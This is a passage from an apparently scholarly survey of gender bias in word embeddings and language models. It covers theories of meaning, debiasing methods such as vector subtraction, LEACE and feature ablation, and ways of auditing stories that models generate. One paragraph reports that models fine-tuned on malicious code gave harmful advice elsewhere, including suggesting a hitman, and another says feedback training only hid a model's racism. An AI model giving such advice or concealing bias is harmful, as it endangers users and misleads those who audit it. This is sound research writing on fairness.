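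Caliskan and colleagues presented their results as confirming what the philosopher W. V. O. Quine suspected, that word meanings reflect regularities in a culture. In *Language is biased. What should engineers do?*, the cultural historian Ben Schmidt (2016) objected to the draft's move from similarity between vectors to conclusions about meaning. He argued that a compressed table of co-occurrences cannot establish a theory of meaning on its own, and that vectors could confirm Quine's view only for someone who already accepted that they represent meaning accurately.

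Schmidt also worried that the draft excused engineers. Nobody needs an ethicist to know that a job-recommendation engine should not steer people by gender, and he thought telling engineers to consult one before changing the vectors would in practice mean telling them to do nothing. This criticism is a little harsh, since the draft does call stereotypes bad in hiring. Schmidt allowed that the draft could be read as advice to correct vectors when using them rather than when publishing them.

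In another comment on the Princeton post, Harald Korneliussen observed that a text ranting about the association between men and programming would probably strengthen that association in any vectors trained on it. In the same way, an essay protesting that people always assume a nurse is a woman puts "nurse" near "woman", while an essay arguing that men make good nurses puts it near "men". Readers would take much the same point from both essays, but the essays would move the vector for "nurse" in opposite directions. The deeper problem is that word vectors do not record what people assert, deny and infer. A richer notion of use that included these would avoid this problem.

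Quine's work supports the draft better than the vectors do. He argued that there is no clear line between sentences that are true because of what their words mean and those that are true because of how the world is. If he was right, nobody can draw a sharp boundary that puts "works in healthcare" inside the meaning of "nurse" and "is a woman" outside it. But a blurred boundary still leaves clear cases on either side, and Resnik's contradiction test puts these two phrases on opposite sides.

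The paper appeared in *Science* in April 2017 with more modest framing. Its title changed from the claim that semantics learned from text "necessarily contain human biases" to the claim that they "contain human-like biases". In the draft, Caliskan and colleagues had claimed to demonstrate Quine's suspicion for the first time, but in the published version they acknowledged that corpus linguists had long known that texts capture cultural stereotypes. They also took a more favorable view of intervention than in the draft, ending the new abstract with the hope that their methods will help people identify and address sources of bias.

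In a University of Bath announcement (2017), Bryson still said the research showed that implicit biases are part of what a word means. Caliskan said in Popular Science's *Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias* that AI trained on human language would "necessarily" absorb its biases.

When someone told Bryson that she had proved prejudices true, she replied that some biases reflect part of historical reality and others do not. For instance, people associate the right hand with good and the left with bad because of a long cultural tradition, not because anything is wrong with left hands. On her view, a stereotype can be part of a word's meaning and still be false. The example fits poorly with a hypothesis in the same post, that stereotypes are simply real regularities that society has decided to change.

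### Resnik's argument from how models learn

Resnik agrees with Narayanan that a model trained on text has no way to sort its biases, but he rejects the draft's view of meaning. He distinguishes a hard-core version of the distributional hypothesis, that meaning is distribution, from a moderate one, that distribution is part of what goes into meaning. He notes that even Zellig Harris wrote only of distributional relations that "correlate with some aspect of meaning". Resnik thinks the standing meaning of "nurse" includes nothing about gender, so a model's association of the word with "she" is a fault. He argues that the design of language models makes such faults inevitable.

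His argument starts from what developers train a model to do, which is to match the probabilities of human writing as closely as possible. In principle, the measure of success is the relative entropy

D(p_L ‖ p_M) = Σ p_L(w) log [ p_L(w) / p_M(w) ]

Here w is a sequence of words, p_L(w) is its probability in human language and p_M(w) is the probability the model gives it. The sum is zero only if the two probabilities are equal for every sequence.

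Resnik adds that a model that comes close must have picked up much of the hidden structure that led people to write as they do, including grammar and everyday physics, but also racism, sexism and misinformation. Because the formula refers only to the probabilities of words, he infers that a model cannot distinguish what defines a nurse from what happens to be true of nurses, or from what it would be objectionable to assume about them. Later training adjusts this structure without making it visible, so suppressing a bias in one place may only move it to another, which he compares to squeezing a balloon.

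The inference from the formula to the model is the weakest step. The formula has no terms for nouns or verbs either, yet models learn to use both. Resnik himself says that a good model captures the structure behind people's writing. That structure includes people's ability to tell a definition from a stereotype, and text contains evidence of this ability. A writer usually has to explain a nurse who has no connection to healthcare, but often does not have to explain a male nurse. People also write a lot about which assumptions are offensive.

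Resnik considers this reply and concedes that he has no proof that models fail to encode the distinctions. He thinks the burden of proof lies with those who say they do, and he won't accept a model's answers to direct questions as sufficient evidence, because a bias can persist despite them. GPT-4's success in telling principled connections from statistical ones would therefore not convince him. The experiment that shifted models' judgements of generics by changing their hidden states comes closer to what he asks for, but it concerned what is characteristic of a kind, not what is objectionable to assume about a person.

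A model could also represent the distinction and fail to use it. In semantic leakage, for example, a job advertisement that someone walked past may affect a model's guess about their gender, even if the model can explain that walking past it is not evidence of gender. Training on text alone does not guarantee that a model will keep a stereotype out of inferences where it does not belong, so a weaker version of Resnik's conclusion still holds.

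He answers the objection that people are biased too by saying that developers can change a model's design, and that people have long experience of each other's prejudices. Many Black parents in the United States, for example, prepare their children for encounters with the police. He accepts that models built differently might be less useful, at least for a time. When a critic asked for evidence of harm, he looked for systematic studies of harm in real use and had surprising difficulty finding any. He still thinks signs of danger in the laboratory should justify caution, as they do with a new drug.

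### What human feedback adds

Developers of current chatbots train them on human ratings as well as on predicting text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This gives the model some information about what people find acceptable, so it is no longer strictly true that it has no means of telling an acceptable inference from an objectionable one.

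Resnik doubts that this information is good enough. A small number of raters follow instructions that reflect the developers' own biases, and norms change. During the Great Depression, he notes, there was a stigma attached to wearing glasses. Developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its original state, because otherwise it may produce gibberish that happens to score well. In the usual form, they maximise

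average reward − β × D(new model ‖ original model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the original odds between two answers by exp(difference in reward / β). Suppose the original model continues a sentence about an unspecified nurse with "she" nine times as often as with "he". If the reward for "he" is higher by 2.2β, the odds become even, because exp(2.2) is about 9. The penalty therefore makes correction costly but does not rule it out.

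A harder problem is that the correction reaches only the situations that raters saw or that the second model treats as similar. Raters are unlikely to have judged which pronoun a model uses for someone who merely walks past an advertisement for a nurse. Hofmann and colleagues, whose work on dialect Resnik cites, concluded that feedback training had superficially hidden the racism in the models they tested but left it unchanged at a deeper level.

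Resnik also cites Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to write malicious code and found that the models then gave harmful advice on other subjects. One suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. Resnik takes this as evidence of how little anyone knows about the effects of further training. But the result also counts against his claim that models have no basis for separating the acceptable from the unacceptable. Training on bad code could hardly have led to advice about murder unless the model already represented the two as similar in some way. One obvious possibility is that it represented both as things people condemn. The model had apparently learned some distinction of this kind, though its developers could not rely on it.

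Resnik suggests designing systems that separate a word's standing meaning from what it conveys in a particular context. Card and colleagues (2022) used this distinction to measure the dehumanisation of immigrants. The standing meaning of "Mexican" includes being human, so a writer who uses the word where "vermin" or "disease" would fit is adding that association. A hiring system built on the same principle might use only the standing meaning of "nurse" to judge who could be one. Resnik does not want to return to lists of necessary and sufficient conditions, but he leaves open how designers would decide what belongs to the standing meaning.

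### A definition and a prototype

In *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, Rudolph, Shech and Tamir suggest that a concept may have both a definition, which determines what falls under it, and a prototype. A male nurse fully meets the definition of a nurse, though he is far from the prototype.

They describe a prototype as a set of weights. The prototype for the colour of apples might be 70% red, 25% green and 5% yellow. A language model produces similar numbers when it continues "Apples are the color", so they propose using its probabilities as evidence of the prototypes held by the people who wrote its training text. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT tended to interpret "she" as the nurse in sentences about a nurse and a doctor, even where that reading made little sense.

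A prototype also supplies generalisations, such as "nurses are women", which people then apply to individuals. Rudolph and colleagues distinguish three ways in which this can be biased:

- **The generalisation is false.** About 85% of nurses in the United States were women in 2017, so a model that used female pronouns for 95% of nurses would misrepresent them.
- **It is true but fragile.** A model that used female pronouns for 85% would match the facts, but the facts depend on social arrangements that could change, and the generalisation may fail in another country or decade.
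- **It is true and robust, but relying on it is wrong.** Women are shorter than men on average for biological reasons. A coach who rejects Jan from a basketball team on that basis still treats her unfairly, since she may be tall or play well.

The first two kinds depart from standards of accuracy or reliable prediction, and the third departs from a moral standard. The classification helps an auditor because each kind needs different evidence. An auditor can detect the first with employment figures and the second by comparing countries or periods, but establishing the third requires a moral argument, however much data is available. The boundary between the last two is less clear than the examples suggest, because height matters in basketball only under rules that people made.

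Much of the training text comes from the internet, and Rudolph and colleagues consider the worry that it may not represent how people ordinarily speak. They think a radical difference is implausible, since models show many of the same biases as human subjects. They grant that such a difference would make a model's outputs unreliable evidence of ordinary speakers' concepts.

Even a perfect sample of ordinary speech would not fully show what people find typical, because they tend not to mention what everyone assumes. This is why "male nurse" is a frequent phrase. A model's probabilities show what people are likely to write next, which can differ from what they find typical. Feedback training adds to the problem. Glaese and colleagues (2022) gave raters a rule against stereotypes and other harmful generalisations about groups, with no exception for true ones. Once a model has learned to follow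 such a rule, its answers reflect the rule more than the prototypes of the people who wrote its training text.

### Debiasing as conceptual engineering

Conceptual engineering is the deliberate attempt to change the concepts people use. Astronomers did this when they adopted a definition of a planet that excluded Pluto, and activists did it when they got rape by a husband recognised as rape. Philosophers have mostly concentrated on definitions, but Rudolph and colleagues argue that prototypes need attention too. People who accept that a husband can commit rape may still picture a rapist as a stranger in a dark alley, and may mistake a male nurse for a doctor even though they accept that men can be nurses.

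They propose debiasing language models as a way to help people revise such prototypes. They argue that so many people now read text written by models that a model that wrote about male nurses more often could shift readers' expectations, much as films and newspapers do. Leaving the bias in place could strengthen the stereotype, because models can exaggerate what they learn. In one set of images, cooking was 33% more likely to involve women than men, and a model trained on those images raised the disparity to 68%.

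The effect on readers is a prediction based on studies of other media and on how quickly people have adopted chatbots. There is little direct evidence that people learn stereotypes from reading, or that they could unlearn them that way. Rudolph and colleagues also see a danger if this did work, because only a few companies can train the largest models, and those companies would be choosing which concepts to promote.

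### What keeps a stereotype in place

In *Engineering Social Concepts*, Neufeld (2024) gives a reason to expect such efforts to fail. She starts from Eleanor Rosch's two principles, that concepts should give as much information as possible for little mental effort, and that the properties people perceive come in bundles. Manes occur on lions, for example, but not on taxis. Useful concepts follow these bundles, so they tend to include features that are common among a category's members (high prevalence) or that are good signs of membership (high cue validity). Being a woman is common among nurses but a poor sign of being a nurse, since most women are not nurses.

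If concepts consisted only of such statistics, they would return to their old form after any attempt to revise them. Neufeld gives the example of a campaign that persuades people to associate pit bulls with friendliness. The old association would soon return if people kept encountering reports of aggressive pit bulls. By the same reasoning, people who learned to picture nurses as equally likely to be men or women would unlearn this in hospitals where most nurses were women. Reformers would have to change who becomes a nurse, or at least what people see and hear about nurses.

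Rudolph and colleagues are less pessimistic. Neufeld counts news, pictures and what other people say among the inputs that shape a concept, so text from a widely used model would be an input too. Whether that text could shift the prototype depends on how much of what people learn about nurses comes from it and how much comes from meeting them. This is part of the disagreement, and neither paper measures it.

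Neufeld's own solution depends on a part of concepts that statistics leave out, which is people's beliefs about why a kind has its features. She cites evidence that people treat intelligence as dependent on hard work in female professors but not in male ones. Even if both concepts included "smart" and "hard-working" as equally typical features, a lazy male professor could still seem brilliant when a lazy female professor would not.

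The same statistics can fit more than one causal account. Yellow teeth and lung cancer occur together because smoking causes both, but the correlation alone would also fit the theory that yellow teeth cause cancer. Someone could attribute the aggression of pit bulls to their nature, which supports banning the breed, or to irresponsible owners, which supports rules for owners. Both views fit the same rate of bites, so a person who moves from one to the other need not move back after new observations.

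For example, one person may think most nurses are women because women are naturally caring, and another may think it is because of how schools, employers and families have treated the job. Both can accept the figure of 85%, but only the first has reason to doubt that a man is suited to the work. Neufeld adds that even in a fairer world, revising the statistics alone would not be enough, because people can explain new facts away. Someone who believed in natural caring could treat each additional male nurse as an exception.

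This shows only that people can keep a new causal belief despite the old statistics. The old belief fits those statistics equally well, and Neufeld reports that people tend to explain what they see by inner nature and overlook outside causes. She suggests countering this tendency with evidence that separates the two explanations, such as comparisons of dog breeds whose owners are alike. There is also some evidence that children can attribute an association like the one between girls and pink to social constraints.

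A text or a model may contain the belief that most nurses are women because of women's nature, or the belief that social conditions are the cause. An association score cannot distinguish the two, because both put "nurse" near "woman". An auditor could instead describe a country that had long recruited boys and girls equally into nursing, with the same pay and encouragement, and ask a model to estimate what share of the country's nurses are women. An answer that stayed near 85% would suggest that the model contains the first belief.

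### Where the fault lies in "nurse"

These views differ on what is wrong with the same association. Neufeld writes about people's concepts, so the entry on models in her row is an extension of her view.

| View | Fault in the model | Fault in the language or concept | Fault in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan and colleagues, 2016 draft | Acting on the association where it does harm, as in hiring | None in the meaning of "nurse", which includes the association | Past and present inequality between men and women |
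| Resnik | Learning the ties to "she" and to "hospital" in the same way | None in the standing meaning, though people's writing carries their prejudices | Gender bias about roles and pay |
| Rudolph and colleagues | Using female pronouns for 95% of nurses when 85% are women | A prototype weighted too heavily towards women | The social factors behind the 85% |
| Neufeld | Explaining the 85% by women's nature | A concept with the same explanation built in | The social structures that produce the 85% |

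The disagreement is sharpest over a model that uses female pronouns for exactly half of nurses, which an engineer might regard as unbiased. By the draft's standard, the model has lost information. Resnik could welcome it as long as users who asked could still learn from it that most nurses are women. On the classification that Rudolph and colleagues propose, 50% is a false generalisation about American nurses, so correcting a bias of the second kind has introduced one of the first kind. They could reply that conceptual engineering is about what a concept should be like, and that this question has no factually correct answer. But an auditor who accepts that reply for the 50% model needs a further reason to judge the 95% model by the employment figures.

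## Removing an association while keeping the meaning

Suppose an engineer wants a system to lose the association between "nurse" and "woman" but keep the one between "nurse" and "hospital". Both associations are patterns in the same numbers, so the engineer needs a way to change one without changing the other. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found the first association in the Google News vectors, also proposed the best-known method for removing it.

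### Subtracting a gender direction

The method starts by finding a direction that represents gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences are not parallel, partly because some words have other senses, as in "man the station", so they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation, and they took it as the gender direction, g.

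Next they listed the words that are gendered by definition. They searched a dictionary for definitions containing words like "female" or "brother" and checked the results by hand, which left 218 words out of 26,377. A classifier trained on this list extended it to 6,449 entries in the full vocabulary of 3 million.

The third step, called neutralising, changes every word that is not on the list. It subtracts the part of the vector that lies along g and rescales what is left to length 1:

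w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

In an invented example, each word vector has three coordinates, which stand for gender (positive is female), healthcare and family. "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "mother" is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and "father" is (−0.6, 0, 0.8). The gender direction is (1, 0, 0), so "nurse" and "mother" both have a gender component of 0.6. "Mother" stays the same because it is on the list, while "nurse" is not on it and becomes (0, 0.8, 0), or (0, 1, 0) after rescaling. The cosine of "nurse" with "mother" falls from 0.36 to 0, and its cosine with "father" rises from −0.36 to 0.

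If the engineer had left "mother" and "father" off the list, the same step would have turned both into (0, 0, 1), making them indistinguishable. The 0.6 in "mother" is part of the word's meaning and the 0.6 in "nurse" is a stereotype, but the vectors don't encode that difference, so the engineer has to specify it with the list.

A last step, equalising, gives the two words in a pair like "grandmother" and "grandfather" the same vector apart from gender, so that "babysit" is equally close to both. But English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation and not "grandmother" one, and equalising removes this useful distinction.

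The method worked well in the researchers' own tests. American crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 "she"–"he" analogies to be stereotypes before the change and 6% afterwards. The vectors now completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

The list is harder to defend. It contains "housewife", "maid" and "ballerina", so these words keep their ties to women. It also contains "estrogen", although Bolukbasi and colleagues note that men have some. They call the choice of words subjective and say it should ideally suit the application. They also note that nursing as a profession is gender-neutral, whereas they say only women nurse babies. A single vector for "nursing" has to cover both senses, so either listing the word or leaving it off is wrong for one of them.

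*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) found that debiasing with the extended list had the opposite of its intended effect. Among strongly gendered analogies, it preserved only 16.5% of the appropriate ones but 80.0% of the biased ones. The list includes "wolf cub" and "au lait" but not "godfather".

They suggested replacing the list with a rule. They computed one direction from pairs like "man" and "woman" and another from stereotyped pairs like "doctor" and "midwife", then neutralised a word only if it aligned more strongly with the second direction than the first. This preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones. They call the method unsupervised, but somebody had to decide that "doctor" and "midwife" are a stereotyped pair.

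### When subtraction amounts to different training text

Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, subtraction has the same effect as training on unbiased text. Word2vec implicitly approximates a large table M, whose entry for each word and possible neighbour is their PMI minus a constant. It learns one set of vectors for words and another for neighbours, and approximates the entry for word w and neighbour x by the dot product of w with x's neighbour vector, x_c.

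A word is unbiased with respect to a pair such as "she" and "he" if its two entries are equal. In the earlier example, "nurse" had a PMI of 2 with "she" and 0 with "he", so it was biased. The proof takes three lines:

w is unbiased if w · (x_c − y_c) = 0

If the neighbour vectors are λ times the word vectors, then w · (x_c − y_c) = λ w · (x − y)

Subtraction makes w perpendicular to x − y, so the right-hand side is 0

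The theorem requires the vectors to reproduce the table exactly, which a few hundred dimensions cannot do for a real vocabulary. The engineer must also remove every direction that the pair differences span, and must not rescale the vectors to length 1 beforehand. Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled their vectors first and removed only the main direction, so the theorem does not cover the procedure they published.

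Even when the guarantee applies, it covers only the pairs the engineer used. A word that is unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" may still be closer to "policeman" than to "policewoman". The definition of bias also applies equally to "mother" and "nurse", so the theorem doesn't help the engineer choose which words to put on the list.

The same paper contains the proof that WEAT overestimates bias. Cosine divides by the vectors' lengths, which in word2vec and GloVe depend on how often the words occur. Suppose "nurse" has length 1 and a dot product of 1.2 with both "woman" and "man", so it is unbiased by the definition above. If the vectors for "woman" and "man" have lengths 2 and 3, the cosines are 0.6 and 0.4, and WEAT measures an association. It would measure none only if "woman" and "man" were equally frequent.

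This proves a little less than Ethayarajh and colleagues claim. Dividing by the vector lengths can hide a bias as well as create one. Dot products of 1.2 and 1.8 would be a real difference, but with the same vector lengths as before, both cosines would be 0.6. Their other argument concerns tests with one word in each target list, where the effect size is always 2 or −2. In these tests, "door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they were "man" and "woman". Real tests use longer lists, which makes such reversals harder to produce.

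As an alternative, they propose the relational inner product association (RIPA):

β(w) = w · b, where b = (x − y) / |x − y|

With several pairs, b is the main direction of their differences. Under the theorem's conditions, β is proportional to log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)], the PMI-based score that Valentini and colleagues later recommended. An auditor can therefore compare how gendered a word is in the text with how gendered it is in the vectors.

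On Wikipedia, "nurse" leaned towards female by 0.190 in the text and by 1.047 in the vectors. For 68 stereotyped words, the average lean rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors, while for 200 randomly chosen words it barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.119. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to second-order ties, which pull together words that share neighbours. They had to assume two constants to make the comparison, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

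### What is left after subtraction

Second-order ties also limit what subtraction can do. Subtraction alters one direction out of 300, so most pairs of neutral words stay about as close as they were. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original Google News vectors, leaving out words gendered by definition, and sorted their debiased vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender association 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing.

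After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A classifier trained on 1,000 gendered words could recover the original gender association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. It was even more accurate, at 96.5%, on vectors that another group had trained from the start to keep gender in a single removable coordinate. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that such methods mostly hide the bias.

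Some of this clustering may have little to do with gender. O'Reilly's *De-biasing language*, a commentary on the paper, suggests that "nurse" and "caregiver" may be close because both are about caring. The most male words in the test included "rookie" and "training camp", and the most female included "bra" and "breastfeeding". Sports terms would probably cluster together even in a society where women played as much sport as men. Bolukbasi and colleagues had tried to separate gender from other causes of similarity by measuring how much of the similarity between two words disappears when the gender direction is removed. They attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. But this measure uses the same direction that Gonen and Goldberg consider inadequate, so it may miss part of gender's contribution.

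Whether the clusters came from gender or from subject matter is less important if a program learns from past hiring decisions. Gonen and Goldberg describe a résumé classifier that is not given applicants' gender but learns from stereotyped words in the résumés to prefer men. Such a classifier could use the clusters in either case.

Removing more directions does not solve the problem, because removals after the first mostly lose meaning and do not reliably reduce bias. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) removed one gender component after another from GloVe, word2vec and FastText vectors. Bias along the gender direction fell almost to zero after the first removal, but this was nearly guaranteed, since the first component is essentially the gender direction. The WEAT score changed slowly and sometimes rose again. With each removal, the vectors moved further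 from their original positions and words lost more of their original neighbours.

Standard similarity tests may miss the loss of correctly gendered information if they contain few gendered words. Dev (2020), in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations*, therefore added a version of WEAT that measures how much of this information remains, where higher scores are better. A method that made "mother" and "father" identical would score badly on it, even if it did well on tests of bias.

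### Erasing a concept from hidden states

Concept erasure modifies a language model's hidden states as the model computes them, because these vectors change with the context and an engineer cannot edit them in a fixed table. It uses labelled examples, such as biographies marked as being about a woman or a man, to find the information to remove.

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for when this succeeds against linear classifiers, which make predictions from a weighted sum of the coordinates. No such classifier can do better than ignoring its input if, and only if, the average vector is the same for every group. The method meets this condition with the smallest possible change:

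r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the part correlated with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

The guarantee does not rule out every way of telling the groups apart. Suppose that, after erasure, one coordinate is −1 or +1 for women, equally often, and always 0 for men. Both groups average 0, so the condition holds, but squaring the coordinate gives 1 for every woman and 0 for every man. Without squaring, a cut-off at 0.5 correctly identifies half the women and all the men, which is 75% correct when the groups are the same size. This is consistent with the theorem because "better" there means a lower average penalty, which is what classifiers minimise in training, not a higher share of correct answers.

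*LEACE* tested the method on BERT with short biographies labelled by profession and gender. It measured bias as the gap between women and men in how often a classifier correctly identified their profession, averaged over professions with larger gaps given more weight. Erasing gender cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap widened to 0.158, so most of the improvement was lost even though the vectors still satisfied the guarantee.

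One reason this can happen is that the guarantee concerns women and men overall, not women and men within a profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts this global condition with one that applies separately within each category of the task. Imagine 100 women, of whom 80 are nurses and 20 surgeons, and 100 men with the proportions reversed. If the vectors record only profession (1 for a nurse, 0 for a surgeon) and gender (1 for a woman, 0 for a man), the only information left after erasure is the quantity

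profession − 0.6 × gender

Its average is 0.2 for both women and men, as the guarantee requires. The erasure achieves this by correcting each individual's score for gender, so female nurses score 0.4 and male nurses score 1, while female surgeons score −0.6 and male surgeons score 0. A cut-off of 0.2 would still separate the professions, but real vectors contain noise, and the resulting mistakes would fall mostly on female nurses and male surgeons, who fit the stereotype.

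Erasing a concept has larger side effects when the model needs that concept. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of several language models. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised the error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. An engineer who used the older method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. Gender is a much narrower concept, and *LEACE* calls for experiments on narrower concepts.

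### Switching off features

Erasure needs the engineer to know in advance what to remove. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a method that starts from what a classifier actually uses. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary:

x = Σ fᵢ vᵢ + b + error

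Each vᵢ is a direction, fᵢ is how active feature i is, and b is a constant. Many features are active on texts that share something recognisable, such as female names or words about nursing.

Marks and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that used the hidden states of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. To make the task as hard as possible, they used training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's output, and made a short list of the most influential features. A person then looked at what each of these responded to and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. The table gives results, in per cent, on test data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

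| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Features switched off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Features switched off, classifier retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier had mostly learned to detect gender. After retraining with the chosen features turned off, it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining helped here, whereas refitting after linear erasure had brought back much of the bias. The two experiments used different models, numbers of professions and measures of bias, so they do not show which method is better.

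The person used their knowledge of what a nurse is to keep the feature for nursing words and discard the feature for "she". No statistic could have made this choice, because the two features predict the label equally well in the training data and both are correlated with gender. Compiling the list of 218 words took the same judgement, but here the person only had to consider a few features, all of which had been shown to affect the classifier.

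An engineer can switch off only the features that the autoencoder has found. In the Pythia experiments, the error term accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the hidden states, and gender information could remain in it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) examined a classifier of the same kind with a general autoencoder and then with one fine-tuned to pick up rarer concepts. The fine-tuned autoencoder revealed additional features for gendered pronouns and names, which an engineer using only the general one might have missed.

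*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the task on three language models with a different way of ranking features. Accuracy was similar or slightly better, and the classifiers' answers matched gender close to 50% of the time. People still had to identify the gender features by hand. The task is a favourable case because it involves only two professions and one unwanted signal. A real screening program might use hundreds of features whose relevance is debatable.

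### Building a model around concepts

An alternative is to design the system to base its decisions on concepts that people can inspect. In a concept bottleneck model, a first stage estimates a set of concepts and a second stage makes its prediction from those estimates alone. A model for hiring nurses might estimate whether an applicant has a licence, how long they have worked on a ward and which specialities they know. An auditor could change one estimate and see whether the decision changes.

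The classic design requires someone to choose the concepts in advance and label examples of each. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) avoids this by letting the model learn its own concepts. Small modules attached to several layers of a language model compress the hidden states into a limited number of dimensions. The final prediction uses only summaries of these dimensions. After training, a language model proposes names for the dimensions based on the phrases that activate them.

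The researchers test whether the dimensions matter by removing those that most support a prediction and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number at random. A larger effect shows that the prediction depends on those dimensions, regardless of what they are named. The system detected toxic comments about as well as an ordinary model, but it was somewhat less accurate at classifying fine-grained emotions, especially for rare labels.

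Learning the concepts automatically brings back the original difficulty. Ranjbar and colleagues warn that a plausible name can mislead people about what a dimension contains, and that some dimensions may have no clear name. A dimension labelled "patient care" might respond both to descriptions of ward work and to words that are more common in women's CVs. Removing the dimension would show that the decision depends on it, but not whether the descriptions of ward work or the other words are responsible. The classic design makes the choice of concepts explicit, but a stereotype could still raise the estimate of "caring manner" for women.

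### Filtering out the definitions

Auditors of open-ended text also have to decide which associations to leave out of the count. In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) looked for biases that nobody had thought to test for. They asked three models for short stories about characters such as "Emily" or "Jack, a Christian" in 87 locations, from hospitals to stock exchanges. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, listed each character's main traits and split compound traits into simpler ones. The researchers then merged traits with similar meanings.

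A trait Y counts as associated with group A if a chi-squared test finds that its frequency differs between groups (p < 0.05) and if the following score is above zero:

S(Y, A) = [ n(A) − smallest n among the other groups ] / N(A)

Here n is the number of a group's trait lists that contain Y, and N(A) is the total number of lists for group A. In the last stage, Qwen3-32B discards traits that belong to a group by definition, such as "female" for women, and the remaining traits count as bias associations.

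With two characters per story, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, produced 277 such associations for women and 167 for men. For example, women were more often nervous in legal settings, and men were more often supportive in economic ones. Most of the differences were tiny. The average score for women was 0.0045, or about one extra story in 220. When many traits are tested at p < 0.05, some will also appear significant by chance. Because the score uses the smallest value among the other groups, one trait can count for several groups at once, as "anxious" did for both white and Asian characters in legal settings.

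The final filter determines what counts as bias. Under its instructions, the model should discard a trait only if it "can never be applied to other identities". This tests whether the trait is exclusive to an identity, not whether it is part of that identity's definition. Working in healthcare is part of being a nurse, but doctors work in healthcare too, so the filter would keep the trait and count it as a bias about nurses. In the results, "trusts in God" counts as a bias about Christians, although the prompt already specified that the character was a Christian. "Meditates" is among the strongest bias associations for Buddhists.

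Pan and colleagues report that the filter was right for 98% of a sample of 100 traits. They had labelled the sample themselves by whether each trait was exclusive to the group, so the result shows that Qwen3-32B follows this rule, but not whether the rule is a good one.

Resnik's contradiction test would sort some cases differently. Saying that a devout Christian does not trust in God is at least odd, but there is no contradiction in a Buddhist who never meditates or a woman who is calm in court. By that test, a model that makes nearly every Buddhist character meditate is generalising, and the auditor can then ask whether the generalisation is accurate. The test is hard to apply because members of a religion disagree about what belonging to it requires. An auditor could ask people from the group about the disputed traits and publish the count both with and without those traits, so readers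 can see how much of the reported bias depends on the definition.

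## Whether association scores predict how a system treats people

Researchers and auditors often use association scores as a substitute for records of real decisions because the scores are much easier to obtain. This makes sense only if the scores predict how the system treats people. A strong association between "nurse" and "woman" in a CV-screening program does not show what the program does with an actual application, and even if an engineer removed the association completely, someone would still have to check how the program ranked men and women.

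### Words for a group, texts about it and its members

An audit can examine how a model represents the words for a group, how it handles texts about the group, or how well it serves members of the group who use it. Association bias is a bias in representation, such as "nurse" lying closer to "woman" than to "man". A program that works out whom a pronoun refers to may make more mistakes when "she" refers to a farmer than when "he" does, which is a fault in how it handles texts about women. If a phone keyboard predicts men's next words better than women's, it serves women worse and so lacks empirical fairness, which is equal performance for the different groups who use a system.

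In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) object that researchers often treat association bias and empirical fairness as nearly the same thing, or assume that reducing the bias will improve fairness.

A CV can raise both problems, because a woman's CV is both about her and written by her. A screening program could penalise a mention of a women's nursing network, or it could handle her writing style poorly. An auditor could detect the penalty with pairs of CVs that differ only in what they reveal about gender, but detecting the second fault would require CVs that many women and men have written themselves.

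### Four groups and seven words

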